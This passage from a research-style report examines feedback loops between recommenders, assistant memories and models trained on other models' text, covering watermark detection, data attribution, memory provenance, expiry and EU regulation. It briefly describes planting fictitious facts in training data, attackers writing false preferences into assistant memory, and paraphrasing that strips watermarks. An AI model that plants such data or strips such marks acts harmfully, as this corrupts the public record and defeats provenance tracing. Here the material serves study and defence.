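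The order of events is weaker evidence than an experiment, since a friend or a heatwave could have come before both. A list of watched videos may also omit what the feed offered her. An extension that records both recommendations and views, like Yu and colleagues', would fill that gap from then on but not for the previous winter. The assistant's records have a similar gap if they include its conclusion that she likes swimming but not the date or source. People willing to donate their chats may also differ from those who are not.

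### Watermarks that survive training

In the article case, the equivalent of recorded noise is a watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design. Before the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random set of "green" tokens, which the model becomes somewhat more likely to choose. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can recalculate the green sets and count how many of a text's tokens fall within them.

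*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up a trace of the watermark. The researchers call text that leaves such a trace "radioactive". They used Meta's Llama-2-chat to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a watermark. They then fine-tuned Llama-1, an older model trained on different data, on mixtures containing 0% to 100% watermarked text.

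Counting green tokens in the second model's ordinary output did not work well. Each green set depends on the preceding tokens (two in the main experiments), and the second model learns to prefer green tokens only after combinations that appeared in its training text. The researchers therefore fed it watermarked text and checked whether it predicted green tokens more often than chance after those combinations. This test requires access to the model's predictions. For a model available only through a chat interface, they sent it prompts from the first model and scored its answers, counting only tokens that followed combinations common in the first model's text.

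A quarter of the vocabulary was green each time, so a model with no trace should score 25%. The test on the open model used 225,000 tokens, enough for a score of 25.4% to reach a p-value of 0.00001, meaning a clean model would score that high about once in 100,000 tests. Detection therefore requires scoring a huge number of tokens and discarding repeated combinations of tokens. When the researchers skipped the second step, they got extremely small p-values from clean models, which would have led to false accusations.

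The smallest tested share of watermarked text that gave a p-value below 0.00001 was:

| Access to the second model | First developer knows which of its texts the second used | First developer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to its predictions | 1% | 5% |
| Answers only | 1% | 10% |

The bottom right cell is closest to the article case, because model A's developer would have no list of the articles that model B's developer collected. A share of 10% might be realistic in a small fine-tuning dataset whose annotators had used the same assistant. It seems much less likely in a web-scale training set. The experiments also only fine-tuned models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

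The watermark signal in the second model was far stronger when the green sets depended on one preceding token than when they depended on two, and it almost disappeared with four. In a test with English training text, detection was much weaker when the researchers prompted the second model in other languages.

Later training weakens the trace but doesn't necessarily remove it. When Sander and colleagues took a model trained on 10% watermarked text and fine-tuned it again on human text, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can learn to write watermarked text but lose the ability when they train on normal text. The results may be compatible, because Sander and colleagues looked for a signal much fainter than a watermark that appears in the model's ordinary writing.

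### What editing does to the signal

Human editing weakens the trace before the second model trains on the text. If a watermark depends on the two preceding tokens, the signal is in groups of three, and replacing one token disturbs up to three groups. Replacing a fifth of the tokens at random would leave about half of the groups intact, and replacing half would leave only an eighth. But real edits tend to cluster, which leaves whole sentences unchanged, and many of Röttger and colleagues' participants did not edit the model's paragraphs at all.

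*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) presents a watermark that tolerates more editing. For two models, 35 tokens were enough to detect it even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Rewriting a whole text does more damage to a watermark. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detector recognised only 34.9% of one model's watermarked texts and 57.0% of another's after a different language model had paraphrased them. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) cites a proof that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting.

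These studies looked for the watermark in the edited text itself, where one passage is enough for a test. In a second model, all the other training data also weakens the trace. If only half of model A's watermarked groups survive editing and a tenth of the texts come from A, the signal is weaker than the 10% figure in the table implies. Text from other assistants dilutes it further, because their watermarks, if they have any, use different keys.

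A writer who rewords an idea suggested by model A can pass on A's slant without its watermark, so finding no trace of the watermark in model B would not rule out A as the source. Finding a trace would show that B trained on A's text, but not that B had picked up A's slant or that the slant began with A, which might have learned it from an earlier version of B.

Anyone who publishes text can instead plant invented facts in it. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote passages about an invented entity whose attributes a model could learn only from those passages. They designed the passages to get through data filters and to be detectable by an investigator who can only ask the model questions. Google's nonsense queries relied on the same logic. A planted fact shows that a group of documents reached a model, but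 it also adds false information to the public record.

Watermarks can also help trace suggestions that draw on an assistant's memory. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how to watermark existing text by having a language model paraphrase it, and cites work that uses watermarks to detect which texts a system retrieved for its answers. If an assistant retrieved a watermarked description of the swimming club and kept enough of the wording, the watermark might reveal where its suggestion came from.

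### Tracing an output to its training data

Training-data attribution works backward from a model's output. It estimates how that output would change if a particular training example were missing or weighted differently, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains. The developer of model B could in principle take a slanted answer about a planning dispute and rank the articles that contributed most to it.

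The direct method is to retrain the model many times on different subsets of its data, which takes far too much computation for a large model. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how the finished model would change if an example were given slightly more or less weight. But *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found them fragile and inaccurate for larger neural networks. Their estimates are also difficult to check because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data can give different results.

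A training text might also score highly for the wrong reason. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that it may share some other feature with the output. An article about a planning dispute could rank highly because the output discusses the same dispute, not because the model took its slant from the article. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, therefore includes simple text matching as a comparison. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of a further problem, that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

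Even a perfect method would trace the influence on model B only as far as the man's article. It couldn't show that he wrote the article with model A, so an investigator would still need a watermark or a log from his writing tool.

### The methods compared

"None known" in the last column means no known published test that followed an influence from one company's system into another's.

| Method | Access it needs | In the swimming case | In the article case | Tests across companies |
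|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Control of the first system and measurements from the second | Measures how much of a push reaches the assistant | Possible if model A varies its output at random, as with a watermark | None known |
| Holdout or switch-off | Control of a system or connection | Measures a connection's effect, but old traces can distort it | Requires training model B twice | None known |
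| Planted markers | Control of some of the data the second system reads | Shows whether an assistant repeats a planted interest | Shows whether planted texts reached model B | Google's test of Bing |
| Browser extension | Volunteers' browsers | Can vary the feed and record the response | Can record which suggestions a writer accepts | Google and Bing, but separately |
| Data donation | Copies of a person's records from both services | Shows which system mentioned swimming first | Can show how the man drafted the article | None known |
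| Watermark detection | The key and access to model B | Useful only if the assistant retains marked wording | Shows whether model A's text reached model B | None known; tested on two Llama models |
| Training-data attribution | Model B's weights and training data | Does not apply to memory entries | Ranks texts by estimated influence on an answer | None known |

In its test of Bing, Google planted identifiable search results and traced them through people's clicks into Bing's ranking. It did not examine whether Bing's results then changed what people did on Google.

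## What can weaken the loop, and who is able to do it?

One system's influence on a person fades sooner if any step in the loop passes on less of it. The developer of the receiving system can change how that system interprets the data a user leaves behind, the user can withhold or delete that data, and regulators can restrict how companies combine data. The evidence for these measures comes from simulations, benchmarks and studies of single products. No known test has measured how much any of them weakens a loop between two real systems.

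### Allowing for what the feed offered

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for exposure in a record of behaviour by dividing each view by the probability that the recommender would show that video. A view therefore counts for less if the feed was very likely to offer it. This weakens the link where the second system treats exposure as evidence of interest.

Suppose the feed in the earlier example of swimming and cooking videos had 500 videos on each topic to choose from.

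| | Swimming | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the feed shows each video | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Videos shown | 300 | 50 |
| Videos watched | 30 | 10 |
| Videos watched, divided by the chance | 50 | 100 |

The last row estimates what the viewer would have watched if the feed had shown her everything, and it puts cooking ahead by two to one.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that a few large weights can dominate the result when the chance of exposure is small. Each cooking view counts as ten, and the gap of 50 between the topics has a standard error of about 33, so one viewer's history would not establish that she prefers cooking. *DPR* (2023) points out that the probabilities also have to be right. If the developer put the chance of showing each cooking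 video at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the two topics would tie at 50.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) adapts the method to a recommender that retrains repeatedly. Its weights use the chance of each recommendation given what the system had inferred about the user just before making it. Standard weighting fails if that chance is zero, which happens whenever a platform never recommends the same item twice. The adapted version instead uses data from other times when the item was available, but every item must still have had some chance of reaching every user.

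In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method. The correction made people's recommendations less alike in one simulated environment and more alike in another, where feedback had not caused the similarity.

The main version of the method assumes that people's responses to an item stay the same over time. Reweighting can correct a misleading record of the viewer's tastes, but it can't change her tastes back if a winter of swimming videos has made her actually like cold water.

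An assistant's developer would have trouble using any of this without help, because only the recommender has the probabilities. Google could pass them from YouTube to Gemini. Anthropic would need YouTube's cooperation, or at least a history that showed which videos the viewer had searched for and which had been at the top of her feed.

### Keeping some data from outside the loop

A developer can also collect a fixed share of data that the system did not influence, which stabilises a loop, as explained earlier. For a recommender, this means filling a few places in the feed at random. Krauth and colleagues found that a model that learned from randomly chosen items made more accurate predictions in most cases than one that used their correction.

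The drawback for users is that they see some videos picked at random. If 2% of places in the feed were random, a viewer who saw 500 videos a week would get ten random ones. That is too few to reveal much about her, but data from millions of viewers would show how popular swimming is when the feed does not favour it.

The nearest equivalent for a language model is an archive of text from before people wrote with assistants. It would be free of model A's phrasing but wouldn't cover last year's planning dispute. The developer could fill that gap by paying for new text from writers who work without assistants, but would have to trust that they hadn't used one.

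### Recording where a memory came from

Many assistants that adapt to their users assume that a user's recorded history describes the user accurately. *CAPTURE* (2026) points out that this lets anyone who can write to the history steer the assistant. The paper is about attackers who plant false preferences, but a recommender also writes to a user's watch history all the time.

A provenance label would let the assistant treat the swimming entry with more caution. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that every stored memory carry its source, date, supporting evidence, confidence and history of changes. It also recommends separating what a system observed from what it inferred. The entry might then read: "Possible interest in cold-water swimming. Inferred in January from 36 videos, 33 of them from the home feed. The user has never mentioned it."

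Memory software differs widely in how it handles the sources of stored facts. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Mem0, a widely used product, loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, and Memobase deletes its sources. Other systems keep a link from each fact to the text it came from.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built a memory in which every claim must point to at least one passage of the original conversation. If the retrieved claims do not support an answer, the model is told to report that the evidence is insufficient. On 400 questions about 20 long dialogues, the system scored 48.3 out of 100, against 40.7 for the best of five alternatives. On questions it should have declined to answer, it scored 37.5 against 25.0. The paper reports these gains in accuracy but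 no tests of feedback loops. The design also needs extra calls to a language model to write the records and select among them.

The label has to record what prompted the behaviour as well as where the system found it. In the swimming case, if the viewer told her assistant that she had been watching a lot of swimming lately, a link to the conversation would preserve her words but not the feed's influence on them.

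Suppose such labels let a system ignore viewing that a particular system had prompted. The table shows how much the loop would then multiply a steady push in the two-system model, first for gains of 0.5 through the recommender and 0.3 through the assistant, then for the unstable pair.

| What the systems ignore | Gains of 0.5 and 0.3 | Gains of 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | Grows without limit |
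| The assistant ignores viewing that it prompted | 3.7 | 15 |
| Each system ignores viewing that it prompted | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Both systems ignore viewing that either prompted | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Most of the benefit requires no cooperation between the companies, as long as each can recognise the effects of its own suggestions. Even the unstable pair then stabilises. But the calculation assumes perfect labels, and a real assistant would not know whether the viewer looked up the swimming club because of its suggestion or because a friend mentioned it the same day.

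### Asking for more evidence, and letting it expire

A developer could also require more evidence before storing an interest. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used such a rule to build the user profiles for *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark from Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. The profiles draw on more than a million anonymised social media events. Only about 5% were explicit signals, such as likes and follows, and the rest were implicit, such as watching most of a video or scrolling past it.

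Under the rule, each explicit action that supports a preference adds 1 point and each implicit one adds 0.5. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term one needs only 3. Watching 36 swimming videos would add 18 points of implicit evidence, so the viewer's profile would show a short-term interest in swimming but not a long-term one, which seems about right.

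However, the rule treats repeated views as confirmation. A recommender that kept offering swimming videos could bring her to 100 views and 50 points without any change in how much she liked them. At a later stage, when Jiang and colleagues' system links a preference to a deeper motive, it does check whether "algorithmic exposure", a trend or habitual scrolling explains the behaviour better.

Letting memories expire limits how long a mistaken inference can do harm. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives each type of memory its own rate of decay. Memories about hobbies have a half-life of eight days, so 8% of their weight remains after a month. At that rate, the swimming entry would have less than 0.1% of its weight left after three months.

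Expiry works well once a push has stopped, but poorly while the loop is still running. If each new view restored the entry to full strength, one swimming video a week would keep it above 55%. Decay can also remove things the user needs the assistant to remember, such as an allergy. In the same scheme, memories about health fall to 17% after a month. A developer could avoid this by letting inferences expire while keeping what the user has stated.

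Information in a model's weights does not normally expire. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) proposes storing facts about a user in a small trainable module whose parts decay at different rates, so old information fades without a separate removal procedure. This would help with personal facts stored this way, but not with phrasing that model B learned from millions of web pages.

Assistants also have to detect when an interest has ended. Jiang and colleagues tested how well eight combinations of models and memory methods ranked posts before and after a short-term interest expired. Scores ranged from 44.9 to 60.3, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

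### Using a memory only where it helps

A mistaken memory has no effect on an answer if the assistant leaves it out. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often assistants bring in personal details that a question does not call for, agree too readily with the user, or give much the same answer to different questions. Its 1,700 questions are based on the conversations of 20 people. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%.

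GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 99.9 on questions unrelated to the user's interests when it had no memory, and between 38.0 and 77.6 with memory. The comparison slightly favors the model without memory, since it has no memories to overuse. But the analysis also found a plausible cause for the lower scores. Memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as they gave the question, after adjusting for length.

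Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing retrieved memories before the assistant answers. The stronger ones improved scores by up to 20.0% but reduced accuracy by up to 8.5% on a separate test of whether the assistant remembered the user correctly. Gentler ones preserved accuracy but improved scores by at most 6.7%. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes the underlying fault as agents having no step where they can reject a retrieved memory as inappropriate.

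Newer models may show more restraint. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 85.2 for restraint on general questions when it could read the user's full history, and 77.9 with a written summary instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher with the summary, rising from 75.1 to 78.0. Whether a memory makes an assistant more intrusive therefore depends on the model, so a developer would need to test each combination of model and memory type.

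In both studies, the data were at least partly synthetic and the scores measured answers, not what people did next. The viewer would probably go to fewer lakes if an assistant mentioned swimming only when she asked about sport, but nobody has measured the difference.

### What users can do

A user can stop a trace from reaching the second system by disconnecting an app or by keeping her accounts separate, for example by leaving one out of Meta's Accounts Center. This is less convenient, and she may still carry a topic from one account to the other herself.

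Deleting a memory acts later in the chain, and its effect may not last. Suppose the viewer in the two-system model has settled at 50 swimming videos a week, with gains of 0.5 and 0.3, and she deletes the assistant's swimming entry. She watches 35 that week. But the recommender still has its record, she still has the habit, and the assistant still reads her history, so her viewing climbs back above 45 within five weeks. To keep it down, she would also have to disconnect the history or tell the assistant not to infer the interest again.

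There is little evidence on how many people use such controls. The closest is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 80 ChatGPT users who donated their data. The researchers searched the messages preceding 2,050 memory updates for words such as "remember" and "forget". They found that users had asked for only 4% of the updates and ChatGPT had initiated the rest. Twenty-five of the 80 users had made at least one request.

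The search could have missed requests that were worded differently, and it did not count people who edited their memories in the settings. Still, it suggests that most users let the system decide what to remember. They may see little reason to intervene. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had written, so a person who checked the list would mostly find entries that looked right, and an entry about swimming would look right too.

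The same study tested a tool that spots questions likely to produce a sensitive memory and suggests a different wording. More than 94% of the reworded questions prevented the inference while keeping a similar meaning. Such a tool could in principle stop a question about wetsuits from being recorded as a hobby, although its purpose is to protect privacy.

People could also instruct a recommender in words. The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues includes users who comment under a post to ask for less of a topic, and it tests whether the system still complies after one day, three days and a week. Systems scored between 72.6 and 77.5. Unlike deleting an assistant's memory, such an instruction acts on the feed itself, but the viewer first has to realise that she wants less swimming content.

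### What regulators can require

Four provisions of EU law bear on these loops, and none was written for a loop between two companies.

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. An ordinary video recommender or general-purpose assistant usually falls outside it, so the article would not help the viewer. It might cover a hiring tool whose scores return to it through another company's software, but the tool's developer may have no way to see this. It is also unclear whether an assistant that stores memories without retraining "continues to learn".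 The Act's duties take effect in stages, so companies may not have to comply with a provision as soon as it becomes law.

Article 50 of the same Act reaches further in the case of the published article. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic text so that machines can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. The mark can remain in the text when another company collects it, and that company could then filter the text out or give it less weight. But the duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the substance of the user's text unchanged, and a writer's own edits can weaken a mark. A separate duty to tell readers about AI-generated text on matters of public interest does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The man who publishes under his own name could often rely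 on this exception.

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs the user's consent before it combines personal data from a core service, such as a social network or a video platform, with data from its other services or from another company's. It also needs consent to use data from one service in another that it provides separately. If the user refuses, it may ask again for the same purpose at most once a year. This provision bears most directly on the swimming case because it lets the viewer keep her history and her assistant separate without finding a setting. But a gatekeeper might argue that an assistant built into a social network is not a separate service. The rule also does not bind assistant developers that are not gatekeepers, and it has no effect when the viewer types the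 swimming club's name into YouTube herself.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could help researchers find a loop, though it would not weaken one. It lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. Such a request could cover a recommender's exposure logs. It could cover an assistant's memory logs only if the assistant, or a search function within it, counted as one of these services. To study a loop between two companies' systems, researchers would also need a lawful way to match the records.

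The AI Act also has rules for systemic risk, but Kolt and colleagues argue that its definition largely omits the unpredictable and cascading effects of connected systems. They recommend that regulators act early, even with limited information, because an intervention that would have prevented harm at the start may achieve little later. This advice applies especially well to a loop that runs through a model's weights, because removing what a released model has learned is harder than disconnecting two products, which a company can do in a day.

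The US Federal Trade Commission has some access to Meta's internal reviews under a 2020 order. According to EPIC and its co-signatories, the order requires Meta to document its safeguards, undergo an independent assessment every two years and hand over a quarterly privacy report on request. The Commission could use these powers to ask whether Meta's feed distinguishes topics users raise from topics Meta's assistant raises. The order applies only to Meta and is meant to protect privacy.

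### The case for letting systems share

Cutting the connections would also remove what people like about them. Venkatachary argues that someone who searches for running shoes usually wants the brands and styles she prefers, not a list of bestsellers, and that an assistant with access to her records can find the right tyres for her car. Jiang and colleagues regard the current separation between apps as the problem, because each app has information about only one part of a person and no system has the full picture.

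More context can weaken a loop. If the viewer has said in a chat that she hates being cold, an assistant that reads both her chats and her watch history has a reason to doubt that the swimming videos reflect what she likes. An assistant with only the watch history would lack that evidence. A recommender with access to the remark could stop offering the videos.

Portability also makes it easier for a person to leave a product she dislikes, because she can take her memories to a competitor. The Digital Markets Act itself requires gatekeepers to let users transfer their data. A ban on transfers between companies would remove this benefit without affecting the loop inside Meta, and it would favour companies that own both a recommender and an assistant over those that own only one.

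These are strong arguments against strict separation, but they are much weaker against labels, expiry and weighting, which let the data move and change only how much the receiving system infers from it. An exported memory could label each entry as stated by the user or inferred by an assistant. The viewer could still ask for a weekend by a lake, and the new assistant would receive the old one's guess labelled as a guess.

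Labels also have drawbacks. The second company learns more about the viewer from a note that an interest is based on 33 videos from the home feed in January than from the word "swimming" alone. Exact exposure probabilities might also reveal how a platform ranks its videos, which it would want to hide from competitors. A simple mark that separates stated, searched-for and recommended interests would reveal less and still help an assistant decide when to ask before assuming.
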